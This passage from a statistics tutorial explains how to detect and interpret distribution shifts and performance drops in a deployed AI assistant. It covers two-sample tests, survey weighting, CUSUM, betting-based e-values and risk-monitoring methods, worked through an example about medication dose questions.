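Training a classifier to tell recent conversations from reference ones is a poor way to detect a change in something rare. Suppose the classifier recognises every conversation about doses perfectly, and these have doubled from 2% to 4% of the total. It does best by labelling dose conversations "new" and the rest "old", which is right 51% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with 80% power takes about 15,500 test conversations. A test on the classifier's scores would use more of the information than a test on its right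 and wrong guesses. But a developer who suspects a rise in dose questions should count them, and use general tests to look for changes that nobody has thought of.

### What these tests detect in small samples

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared these methods, and most later studies start from their comparison. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), in ten ways. Some alterations added noise, rotated the images or made adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Others removed images of one class, or combined this removal with changes to the images themselves. They varied the strength of the alterations, the fraction of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of new images, and set the false alarm rate at 5%.

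The table gives the percentage of shifts that four of the methods detected, averaged over all the alterations:

| Method | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Label classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 40% | 45% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 11% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

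The label classifier's probabilities worked best overall. In theory they are sufficient only under label shift, but they also detected many other kinds of change. This is convenient because developers often already have such a classifier. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

Detection rates for individual shifts varied widely around the averages. With 200 images, the best method detected 83% of large shifts but only 18% of small ones. When a shift affected 10% of the images, the method detected it 28% of the time with 200 images and 66% with 10,000. Removing some images of one class is the closest analogue to a change in the share of dose questions. The method detected this removal 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. Failing to detect a shift in 200 conversations is therefore weak evidence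 that nothing has changed.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) qualified the finding about separate tests. It reproduced the results of three methods from *Failing Loudly*, with average errors of three to five percentage points. It then tried five families of artificial data in which the features keep the same distribution and only their relation to the label changes. The tests received the features and the label together. Kernel tests and tests on random combinations of columns detected the change in all five families, while KS tests on the individual columns missed it completely in two.

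Comparing the samples one column at a time can miss a change in how the columns relate. Suppose questions about doses used to come mainly from the carers' app by day and from the general app in the evening, and the pattern then reverses. The totals by app, by hour and by topic can all stay the same, so a test has to compare the columns jointly to detect the change.

Pullu and colleagues also ran tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They left the features unchanged, added an artificial label, and changed how the label depended on the features in part of the data. When the change altered between 5% and 10% of the labels, a fast version of MMD detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. No test was reliable when the change altered less than 0.6% of the labels, even though each block had almost three million rows.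 These rates come from a single run of each scenario, and some blocks used to measure false alarms had also helped set the threshold.

On the same table, the KS tests raised an alarm for every block, whether or not its labels had changed. Pullu and colleagues traced this to columns that behave like identification numbers. The researchers had taken the reference rows from the start of one table and the new rows from successive blocks of another, so these columns differed regardless of what customers did. The alarms reflected a real difference between the samples, but it was caused by how the rows were selected.

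The trained classifier does poorly in small samples for a different reason. It has to use half the new cases for training, which leaves too few for either training or testing. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by learning only from the reference sample, which is usually much larger. The method calculates several scores for how unusual a case is, such as its distance from the reference average and from its nearest neighbours. It averages each score over the new cases, then combines the averages, giving more weight to scores that are stable in the reference sample but respond to small artificial changes. A permutation test against reference cases that the method has not yet used controls the false alarm rate.

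Tian and colleagues' method can detect changes much more often than other methods when there are few new observations. With 100 reference photographs and two new ones, both adversarially altered, it detected the alteration 81% of the time, compared with about 15% for the next best method. With four new photographs, it detected the alteration 97% of the time, compared with 52% for the next best method and 7% for a trained classifier. On a difficult artificial problem with 4,000 reference points and 20 new ones, it detected 52% of shifts and the next best method detected 12%. It lost its advantage on that problem when the reference sample was small. With 100 reference points and 50 new ones, it detected 8% of shifts and a kernel test detected 12%.

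Despite these results, a few conversations are not enough to detect every change. In the photograph experiment, every new image was altered. But if dose questions rise from 2% to 4% of conversations, ten random conversations will contain none two times out of three, and no statistic can then detect the rise.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

The calculations so far assume that every conversation had the same chance of reaching a reviewer, but the developer may have good reasons to vary that chance. Suppose a new app handles 5,000 of the 50,000 weekly conversations, and reviewers read 100 from the new app and 100 from the other 45,000. The inclusion probabilities are 2% for the new app and 0.22% for the rest, so each reviewed conversation represents 50 conversations in the first group and 450 in the second.

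Inverse-probability weighting uses these numbers as weights. If reviewers find 11 dose conversations in the new app and one elsewhere, the raw share is 12 out of 200, or 6%. The weighted estimate is

(11 × 50 + 1 × 450) / 50,000 = 2%

So the raw figure is three times too high, although the reviewers followed their plan. The correction makes the estimate sensitive to the conversations with large weights. One more dose conversation would raise the estimate to 2.1% if it came from the new app, or to 2.9% if it came from elsewhere.

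A standard measure of this loss of precision, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 50,000² / (100 × 50² + 100 × 450²), or about 122, so the 200 reviews provide about as much information as 122 random ones. To detect a doubling with 80% power, reviewers would need to read about 640 conversations in these proportions, compared with 390 chosen at random.

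Kish's formula assumes that the property is unrelated to the weights. If dose questions make up 11% of the new app's conversations and 1% of the others, the same 200 reviews give about as much precision as 218 random ones, because the reviewers have concentrated on the app where the share is hardest to estimate. If dose questions are rare in the new app, the reviews may give less precision than 122 random ones. The formula is useful for planning, before anyone knows where the dose questions are. After the reviews, the developer can calculate the standard error directly from the results for each app.

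The same weights can correct a test on whole conversations. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses an audit sample to correct MMD for measurement errors and describes an extension to audits with unequal inclusion probabilities. The similarity between an old and a new conversation is multiplied by the new one's weight. The similarity between two new conversations is divided by the probability that both entered the sample. If conversations enter independently, that probability is the product of their individual probabilities, so the similarity is multiplied by both weights.

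This makes the weights much more uneven. In the example, if the two groups had entered independently at the same rates, a pair from the new app would have a weight of 50 × 50, or 2,500, and a pair from elsewhere 450 × 450, or 202,500. The ratio is 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for single conversations. *Don't Match the Noise* warns that small inclusion probabilities, especially those of pairs, can make the corrected test unstable. It leaves open how to estimate the probabilities when experts chose the cases.

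Shuffling the "old" and "new" labels in the permutation step makes sense only if the reviewers selected both samples in the same way. If the reference was a simple random sample and half the new sample comes from the new app, an ordinary MMD test will probably raise an alarm even in a week when nothing has changed. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing conversations and shuffling labels only within each app. They can check the log separately to see whether the new app's share of traffic has changed.

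Often the developer has to estimate the selection probabilities. Cortes and colleagues analyse two ways to obtain weights from unlabelled data. The first clusters similar cases and calculates the fraction selected in each cluster. The second, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that minimise the MMD between the weighted sample and the population. Both can correct only for differences in the recorded features, so neither would correct the selection bias in the flags.

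### When features and labels shift together

Weighting can correct for known selection, but reviewers still have to read the new conversations. If labeling them is slow or expensive, the developer may want to infer the dose share from the logs alone. The estimate depends on whether the developer assumes covariate shift or label shift, and in practice both the features and the labels may have changed.

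Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a less restrictive assumption called sparse joint shift. The label and at most m features may change in any way, including in relation to each other. The remaining features must keep the same distribution once the label and the changed features are given:

p_new(x_rest | x_changed, y) = p_old(x_rest | x_changed, y)

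For instance, the share of dose questions might double in the carers' app, from 6% to 12%, and stay at 1% in the general app. This can be a sparse joint shift in which the app is the only changed feature. It is not label shift, because carers now send a larger share of the dose questions, and it is not covariate shift, because the share of dose questions within the carers' app has changed.

The time of day can reveal such a change. Suppose 60% of dose conversations and 29.4% of the others take place in the evening, in both apps. The evening share should then rise from 31.2% to 33.1% in the carers' app and stay at 29.7% in the general app. The developer can calculate the share of dose conversations in each app from these evening shares, without reading any conversations. This works only because dose conversations are more likely than others to take place in the evening.

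Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. The new distribution is identifiable (the features determine it uniquely) if the unchanged features have sufficiently different distributions for each label. The condition can fail if more than half of the features may change, because there may be no unchanged features to compare.

The SEES method finds a weight for each combination of label and changed features, so that the reweighted reference sample has the same feature distribution as the new sample. It then applies these weights to the model's errors in the reference sample to estimate the model's accuracy on the new sample. In one experiment, researchers started with Israeli COVID-19 test data in which 40% of both younger and older people tested positive, then raised the rate to 50% among the younger and 80% among the older. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points.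 SEES identified age as the changed feature and estimated a fall of 16.7 points. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

That experiment was designed to satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues also tested two versions of SEES on real differences between US states and between years, where the assumption may not hold exactly. On an employment data set, SEES's typical error in estimating the change in accuracy was about 3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for both older methods. On an insurance data set, the two versions had errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points and the label-shift method had 2.1, so only one version did better. The error tended to grow as more features changed together. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) identifies problems that could affect the original estimation methods and suggests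 improvements.

The main danger for the assistant is that the evening share could rise for a reason other than an increase in dose questions. If school holidays lead more people to use the carers' app in the evening, the calculation will show a rise in dose questions even if there was none. Reviewing a few dozen randomly chosen conversations from that app would be a useful check.

### When a decision determines which labels exist

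So far, every case in the reference sample has had a label. Often, though, someone's decision determines which cases get one. A hospital learns a patient's troponin level, a sign of heart damage, only if a clinician orders the test. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call these selective labels. They make it harder to estimate how a model will perform in a new population, because the labelled cases are unrepresentative of the old population, which itself differs from the new one.

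Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. Let L be the model's error on a case, and let D be 1 if the case has a label and 0 if it does not. The expected error in the new population is then the average, over all old cases, of

[p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × [D / π(x)] × L

where π(x) is the chance that an old case with features x has a label. The first factor adjusts for the change in the population and the second for the missing labels.

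Suppose the assistant answered 10,000 dose questions last year, 80% in English and 20% in German. Pharmacists graded a random 10% of the English answers and a random 2% of the German ones. They found errors in 5% of the graded English answers and 15% of the graded German ones. The developer expects questions from a new market to be split equally between the two languages.

| Method | Estimated error rate |
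|---|---|
| Average of the graded answers | 5.5% |
| Correct only for the new population | 6.7% |
| Correct only for the missing grades | 7.0% |
| Correct for both | 10.0% |

Either correction alone gives a figure well below the 10% the developer should expect. The combined weights are very uneven, because each graded German answer counts 20 times as much as an English one. By Kish's formula, the 840 graded answers give an estimate about as precise as 152 randomly sampled ones would.

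Ulichney and Coston make the estimate less dependent on extreme weights by adding a model that predicts the error from the features. They average its predictions over the new population, then use the weighted labelled cases to correct the predictions. The remaining bias depends on the products of the models' errors, so moderate mistakes matter less than in a simple weighted average.

They tested the method on records from US intensive care units. The model was trained at one hospital and evaluated at three target hospitals, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In the first experiment, they simulated outcomes so that older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Its typical total error was among the lowest, although at two of them a simpler method did about as well. The second experiment used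 real laboratory tests. The methods sometimes disagreed substantially, and nobody could check which was right because the missing results did not exist.

The crucial assumption is selection on observables, also called ignorable selection. It would fail if a clinician ordered the troponin test because a patient looked grey but did not record that. It would also fail if the pharmacists chose German answers that already looked suspicious. The 15% would then be too high, and weighting by language could not correct it. The method also assumes that the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations, so it cannot detect concept shift. When Ulichney and Coston violated either assumption in simulations, all the methods became increasingly biased.

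### Why a detectable shift may be harmless, and a harmful one invisible

A significant result from a two-sample test shows only that the samples differ. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects taken from angles up to 175 degrees with photographs of the same objects from larger angles. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a difference between the training and test sets of the original MNIST data, which were supposed to have the same distribution. The digit 6 leaned slightly further to the right in the training set. The p-value was below one in a billion, but their check for harm found no cause for concern.

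That check uses the classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. Analysts take the cases it most confidently identifies as new, obtain correct labels for them, and measure the original model's accuracy on them. This is an efficient way to find drops in accuracy, but because this sample is selected, an assistant that fails on half of the 20 most unusual conversations may still be doing well on the other new ones.

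The opposite error, missing a real change, is harder to notice. Suppose a regulator halves the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Users keep asking the same questions, in the same words and at the same hours, and the assistant keeps giving the answers that were correct last month. Because the inputs and outputs are unchanged, no test on them can detect the change, however many conversations it includes. Chen and colleagues point out that when the features have not changed, a method that relies on them will estimate no change in performance, even though the true change could be any size.

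Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore argue for separate tests of the data and of performance. Their performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin τ, which the developer sets in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Without such a margin, even a trivial decline will be statistically significant in a large enough sample. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose and leaves language models to future work, but the distinction between data and performance applies to the assistant too.

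Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group. If the share of acceptable dose answers falls from 95% to 75%, the assistant's overall rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, because dose questions are 2% of the total. The researchers suggest comparing the joint distribution of the features and a variable that records whether each answer was correct, which can reveal such a decline even if the average stays the same. This comparison requires correct labels from both periods, which are usually the scarcest data.

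By the earlier formula, reviewers need to grade about 150 dose answers to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power. A random audit finds about four a week, so this would take about 37 weeks. Suppose the reviewers instead use half of their 200 weekly readings on a random sample of the conversations that a classifier marks as likely dose questions. If the classifier is right half the time, they will have 150 dose answers in three weeks, with known inclusion probabilities. They should draw the other 100 readings at random from the unmarked conversations, because the dose questions that the classifier misses may also be the ones that the assistant answers worst.

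## Monitoring continuously as observations arrive

The error rates in a sample-size calculation apply to one test, but a developer who audits every week repeats the test each time. Suppose the alarm goes off when eight or more of 200 audited conversations concern doses. If the true share of such conversations is still 2%, there will be a false alarm in 4.9% of weeks, and the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

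Pooling all the audits since launch and testing the growing total each week helps, but not enough. A two-sided 5% test repeated 50 times on a sample that grows in equal steps gives a false alarm about 32% of the time, and it is certain to give one eventually if repeated forever. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated yes-or-no data whose true mean was 60%. They calculated the usual lower confidence limit, with a 10% error rate, at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The limit was wrong in about 10% of runs when they checked only one sample size, but the proportion of runs with at least one error quickly passed 10% when they checked each size in turn.

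A Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests controls false alarms, but it raises the threshold from 8 dose conversations to 12. The chance of detecting a doubling in any one week then falls from 55% to 11%, and the average wait for detection grows to about nine weeks. A better method would accumulate evidence across weeks, because two consecutive weeks with seven dose conversations each are stronger evidence of a change than either week alone.

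### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. It measures the evidence in each observation by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a stated change has occurred, divided by its probability if it has not. Taking logarithms allows the analyst to add up the evidence. For a doubling from 2% to 4%, a dose conversation adds

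ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693

and any other conversation adds

ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206

About 34 ordinary conversations cancel the effect of one dose conversation on the sum. On average, the sum falls by 0.0063 per conversation if the share is still 2% and rises by 0.0079 if it has doubled.

The developer does not know when the change began, if it did. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how CUSUM deals with this. The sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so its lowest point is the best estimate of when the change happened. The evidence for a change is therefore the height of the sum above its lowest point so far. The developer can calculate this height one conversation at a time:

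W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n)

Here ℓ_n is the log likelihood ratio of the nth conversation, and the alarm goes off when W_n reaches a threshold b. The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome. A week with eight dose conversations in 200 adds 1.59 to the sum, and a week with four subtracts 1.27, unless the sum reaches zero first.

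Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 observations after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112.

### How long detection takes

The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm if nothing ever changes. For a required run length of γ, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the classical lower bound on the average detection delay:

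delay ≥ ln(γ) / D, approximately, when γ is very large

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio per observation after the change, which is 0.0079 here. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations, or about one a year, the formula gives 9.21/0.0079, or about 1,160 observations. At 200 observations a week, that is nearly six weeks.

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM achieves this delay as the false alarm rate approaches zero (reviewed in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). He measured the worst-case delay over all possible change times and all possible observations before the change. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion if the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change (*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, 2026).

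However, the assistant's average delay can be about 410 observations, or just over two weeks, which is much shorter than the formula's estimate of six weeks. The formula leaves out terms that still matter at one false alarm per 10,000 observations, because each conversation provides so little evidence. Setting the threshold at ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000, but the actual run length is about two million, or nearly 200 years of audits. Lowering the threshold to about 4.0 gives the intended run length of 10,000 and the shorter delay.

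The simpler rule of raising an alarm when a week's count of dose conversations reaches nine gives false alarms about as often as CUSUM and takes two and a half weeks to detect a doubling. CUSUM is only slightly faster for a change this large, but it helps more with smaller changes. For a rise from 2% to 3%, a CUSUM designed for that rise takes about five weeks, while the weekly rule takes nearly seven.

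A CUSUM can be very slow to detect a change it wasn't designed for. The version designed for a doubling drifts downwards unless the true share exceeds 2.9%, so if the share rises to 2.5%, the alarm will go off only when chance produces an unusual run of dose conversations.

### Testing by betting

Instead of adding logarithms, the developer can multiply the likelihood ratios and treat the result as winnings in a game. A bettor starts with a stake of one unit and bets against the claim that the dose share is still 2%. Each dose conversation doubles the stake, and each other conversation multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

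0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the game is fair and the bettor cannot expect to make money. A large stake is therefore evidence against the claim. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines an e-value as the result of such a bet: a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is true. Likelihood ratios are the most important example.

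A week with eight dose conversations in 200 multiplies the stake by 2⁸ × (0.96/0.98)¹⁹², or about 4.9. Two such weeks multiply it by about 24, which is enough to raise an alarm if the threshold is 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the claim is true, so a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) emphasises that this holds however long the game continues. The developer can therefore check the stake after every conversation without increasing the error rate.

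CUSUM instead guarantees an average run length. If that average is 10,000, a false alarm is certain eventually, and the chance of at least one in a year of audits is about 65%. In return, CUSUM detects a late change faster than a bettor who started at launch. A normal week with four dose conversations multiplies the bettor's stake by 0.28, so after ten such weeks it has fallen to about three millionths of its starting value. If the share then doubles, the stake needs about ten weeks to reach 20. CUSUM is equivalent to a bettor whose stake is topped up to one unit whenever it falls below that. Because these top-ups are free, Ville's inequality no longer applies.

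*E-detectors* (2022) turns this idea into a general method for detecting changes without assuming a particular family of distributions. A new game starts with one unit at every observation. The analyst either follows the most successful game, as in CUSUM, or adds up the stakes of all of them, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s. For the assistant, the total is

M_n = (1 + M_{n−1}) × L_n

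where L_n is the likelihood ratio of the nth conversation. If nothing has changed, the total grows by an average of one unit per observation, so it takes at least 10,000 observations on average to reach 10,000. Because a single conversation can at most double the money in play, the average also cannot be much above 20,000. The guarantee is thus much closer to the truth than CUSUM's.

Betting also helps when the developer does not know how large the change will be. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes mixtures of detectors for this purpose. The developer could divide each stake equally between bets on a share of 3%, 4% and 6%. The combined stake is always at least a third of what the best bet would have earned alone. If the share doubles, splitting the stake delays detection by at most about 140 audited conversations, or less than a week.

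### Tracking harm instead of change

These methods can monitor errors as easily as topics. Podkopaev and Ramdas started the line of work that does this for deployed models. They argue that an alarm should go off only if a model's average loss, or risk, has risen by more than a tolerance that the developer chooses. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the loss on labelled cases from the reference period, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the original risk.
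2. As new labels arrive, update a lower confidence limit for the current risk. This limit must be valid at all times simultaneously, and one way to construct it is by betting.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to small photographs, and only the thickest consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm. If the test were for any change, an alarm would be correct in all of these cases.

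Their method allows the environment to drift, but it tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate for dose answers is 5% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of five points, the average since launch takes another 40 weeks to reach the limit. Starting a new test at each time step avoids this, but it replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a later procedure that works this way and, on average, detects more harmful shifts sooner.

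Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the observations are independent and that their labels, which may arrive late, reveal the model's loss on the cases the developer cares about. A random audit satisfies the second condition, but a set of complaints does not, because the procedure would estimate the error rate among answers that users complain about. Late labels can also mislead if the delay depends on the result. If pharmacists take longer to grade wrong answers than right ones, the most recently graded answers will look too good.

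### Ignoring changes that the model can handle

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on how unusual each new case looks. They give every labelled case a score, such as the size of the model's error, and rank the new case among the reference cases. If its score is the 20th highest of 1,000, its conformal p-value is about 0.02. If the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects small p-values can multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which is 1.48 when p is 0.02 and 0.6 when p is 0.9.

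On its own, such a bet would also win if the model received more of a kind of case it handles well. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When the inputs change, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of case has become and reweights the reference cases to match. If the reweighting explains the new scores, the first monitor raises no alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, WATCH classifies the change as a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the first does, WATCH classifies it as a concept shift.

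Prinster and colleagues measured the average number of observations between a concept shift and the alarm on three public data sets. They compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas under both kinds of guarantee:

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Risk tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Risk tracking, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
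| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking under the lifetime guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee, its advantage was small on the medical data and absent on the bicycle data. Part of the difference arises because risk tracking requires evidence that performance is worse, whereas WATCH requires only evidence that the scores no longer fit.

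The first four versions of the paper by Prinster and colleagues omitted the assumption that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Without this assumption, the p-values may not be independent, and the paper now includes a counterexample with only three observations. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments. The assumption would matter for a reviewer who chooses the next conversation because the last one contained a dangerous dose, since the order of the conversations then affects what the reviewer reads.

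### Making a few labels go further

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds easily obtained labels from a second model and uses a few real labels to correct the resulting estimate. For the assistant, a language model might grade 1,500 dose answers and mark 8% of them wrong. Pharmacists then grade a random sample of 100. The language model marked 7% of this sample wrong, but the pharmacists find errors in 10%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 7), or 11%.

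This estimate is right on average even if the language model grades badly, though bad grading makes it less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the language model's labels by how well those labels have matched the real ones so far. They then use the estimates in the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

One experiment monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with one real label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average risk crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for real labels alone. In an image experiment, the risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the new method and 800 with real labels alone. A method that used no real labels never raised an alarm. The gains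 are useful but modest, and by default the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high. Alarms came earlier with a better grader, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a much smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free because it does not depend on the quality of the second model or on how the environment changes. But it does require the real labels to come from a random sample of current cases. If the pharmacists graded only flagged answers, they might find errors in 50% of them where the language model found errors in 30%. The method would then add the 20-point difference to the 8% and report an error rate of 28% for all dose answers.

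### Learning what to bet on

All the methods so far require someone to choose a quantity to monitor. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor learn it during the game. Before each new observation, the bettor uses the earlier ones to guess when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it. The return on the next bet is the classifier's score for the new observation minus its average score on a calibration set from before the change. The bettor can revise the classifier any number of times, as long as it never uses the new observation or the calibration set to do so.

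One version trains the classifier on embeddings. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. In a stream of reviews where such mentions rose from 52% to 88%, the version with questions detected the change faster than the other practical methods and usually found the right question. A fixed monitor for atmosphere was slow, apparently because the embeddings of a few example sentences did not capture the topic well. For photographs of birds, combining the two versions was fastest.

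The guarantee on the average run length is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large. In the experiments, 30 cases were enough, but the properties that changed were already common, appearing in at least 17% of cases before the change. A random set of 30 of the assistant's conversations has a 55% chance of containing no dose questions. With such a set, a bettor who asks whether each conversation concerns a dose wins money on every dose conversation and loses none on the others, so the stake grows even if the share of dose questions is still 2%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on the 10,400 conversations from a year of audits. The method also assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are independent draws, and that they come from the same distribution until the change.

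Successive interactions with a language model are often not independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that users adapt to earlier answers and that tool results feed into later prompts, and recommends treating the whole history of an interaction as the unit of analysis. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which carry out a task in many steps. A second model scores each step, and *E-valuator* estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops the run if this ratio gets too high.

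Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality does not strictly apply. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs and set the threshold near the top of these ratios. To have 95% confidence that the system will stop at most 5% of successful runs, they need at least 59 successful calibration runs. On one data set, stopping doubtful runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The guarantee applies only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a change in users' tasks can invalidate it.

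### When silence is evidence

An audit produces 200 observations a week whatever happens, but user reports arrive irregularly. If the chance of a report depends on the state of the environment, a period without reports is an observation too. Suppose reports arrive at random at an average rate of λ₀ per week before a change and λ₁ after it. Each report adds ln(λ₁/λ₀) to the log likelihood ratio, and a silence of t weeks adds

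−(λ₁ − λ₀) × t

If the two rates are equal, both terms are zero and the timing of reports provides no information.

Suppose a clinic reports one wrong dose a week on average. If errors had doubled, it would send two reports a week on average, so each week without a report lowers the log-likelihood ratio for a doubling by 1. After two such weeks, the evidence is 7.4 to 1 against a doubling. The developer may also worry that an update has made the reporting form hard to find, which would cut the rate to 0.2 reports a week. Each week without a report raises the log-likelihood ratio for that hypothesis by 0.8, and after four such weeks the evidence is about 25 to 1 in its favour. A monitor that updates only when a report arrives would miss this failure.

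Leaving out unflagged conversations can also cause false alarms. In the reference period, users flag 100 dose conversations and 490 others a week. If the developer adds 0.693 for each flagged dose conversation and subtracts 0.0206 for each other flagged conversation, the sum rises by 59 in a normal week, when it should fall. This sum omits the 49,410 conversations that nobody flagged. Doubling the dose share would lower the share of conversations without a flag from 98.82% to 98.64%, so each unflagged conversation subtracts 0.0018. Together they subtract 90, and including them makes the sum fall by 31.

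The developer can instead use only the share of flags that concern doses, which is 16.9% in the reference period and 29.4% after a doubling. A flag about a dose then adds 0.551 and any other flag subtracts 0.163. This calculation is also valid and does not require the unflagged conversations, but it leaves out any information in the number of flags.

### A valid alarm with the wrong interpretation

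Both calculations assume that users' flagging habits stay the same. If a newspaper story makes users about twice as likely to flag dose conversations, those conversations rise to 29.4% of flags, although their true share hasn't changed. A CUSUM on the flags then raises an alarm after about 195 flags, or two days, even with the cautious threshold of 9.21.

The mathematics is correct. The guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off when the distribution of flags is the same as before, and that distribution has changed. But the alarm is false as a report about the deployment environment, which has not changed. A stricter threshold would only delay the alarm by a few days, because the flags will keep providing evidence of a change for as long as users remain suspicious.

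A second CUSUM, on the random audit, can help distinguish a change in flagging from a real doubling. Among the next 400 audited conversations, 16 about doses would be 24-to-1 evidence for a doubling, and eight would be about 13-to-1 evidence against it. Turning these ratios into probabilities for each cause also requires prior probabilities. However, a change in the reviewers' guidelines can also set off the audit's alarm.

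Changes in selection can also prevent an alarm. If the dose share doubles while users become half as likely to flag dose conversations, the weekly flags will include 100 about doses and 480 others, almost the same as before. No monitor that uses only the flags can detect the doubling, however long it runs.

More elaborate monitors have the same problem. If WATCH got its labels from flagged answers, and users began to flag wrong answers more readily, the inputs might look the same while the proportion of errors among the flagged answers rose. WATCH would then report a concept shift, even if the assistant was making no more mistakes than before.

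Zhou and colleagues encountered this ambiguity at a hospital in San Francisco, where they monitored doctors' edits to clinical notes drafted by an AI system. After a known update to the model, edits that restructured the note or removed unnecessary content became less common. The new drafts might have been better, or the doctors might have been checking them less carefully. Many of the rheumatologists said the notes had become better organised and contained less unnecessary information. This supports the first explanation, but the evidence came from asking the doctors, not from the monitor.

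## When the system's own decisions determine what is observed

In the examples so far, other people, such as users who had read a worrying newspaper story, changed what reached the monitor. A monitor's own decisions can also change what it observes. Suppose the assistant's reviewers decide which topics to read each week based on how many problems they found in each topic in earlier weeks. They can find problems only in what they read, so the topic they read most tends to supply most of the new evidence, and they then choose it again.

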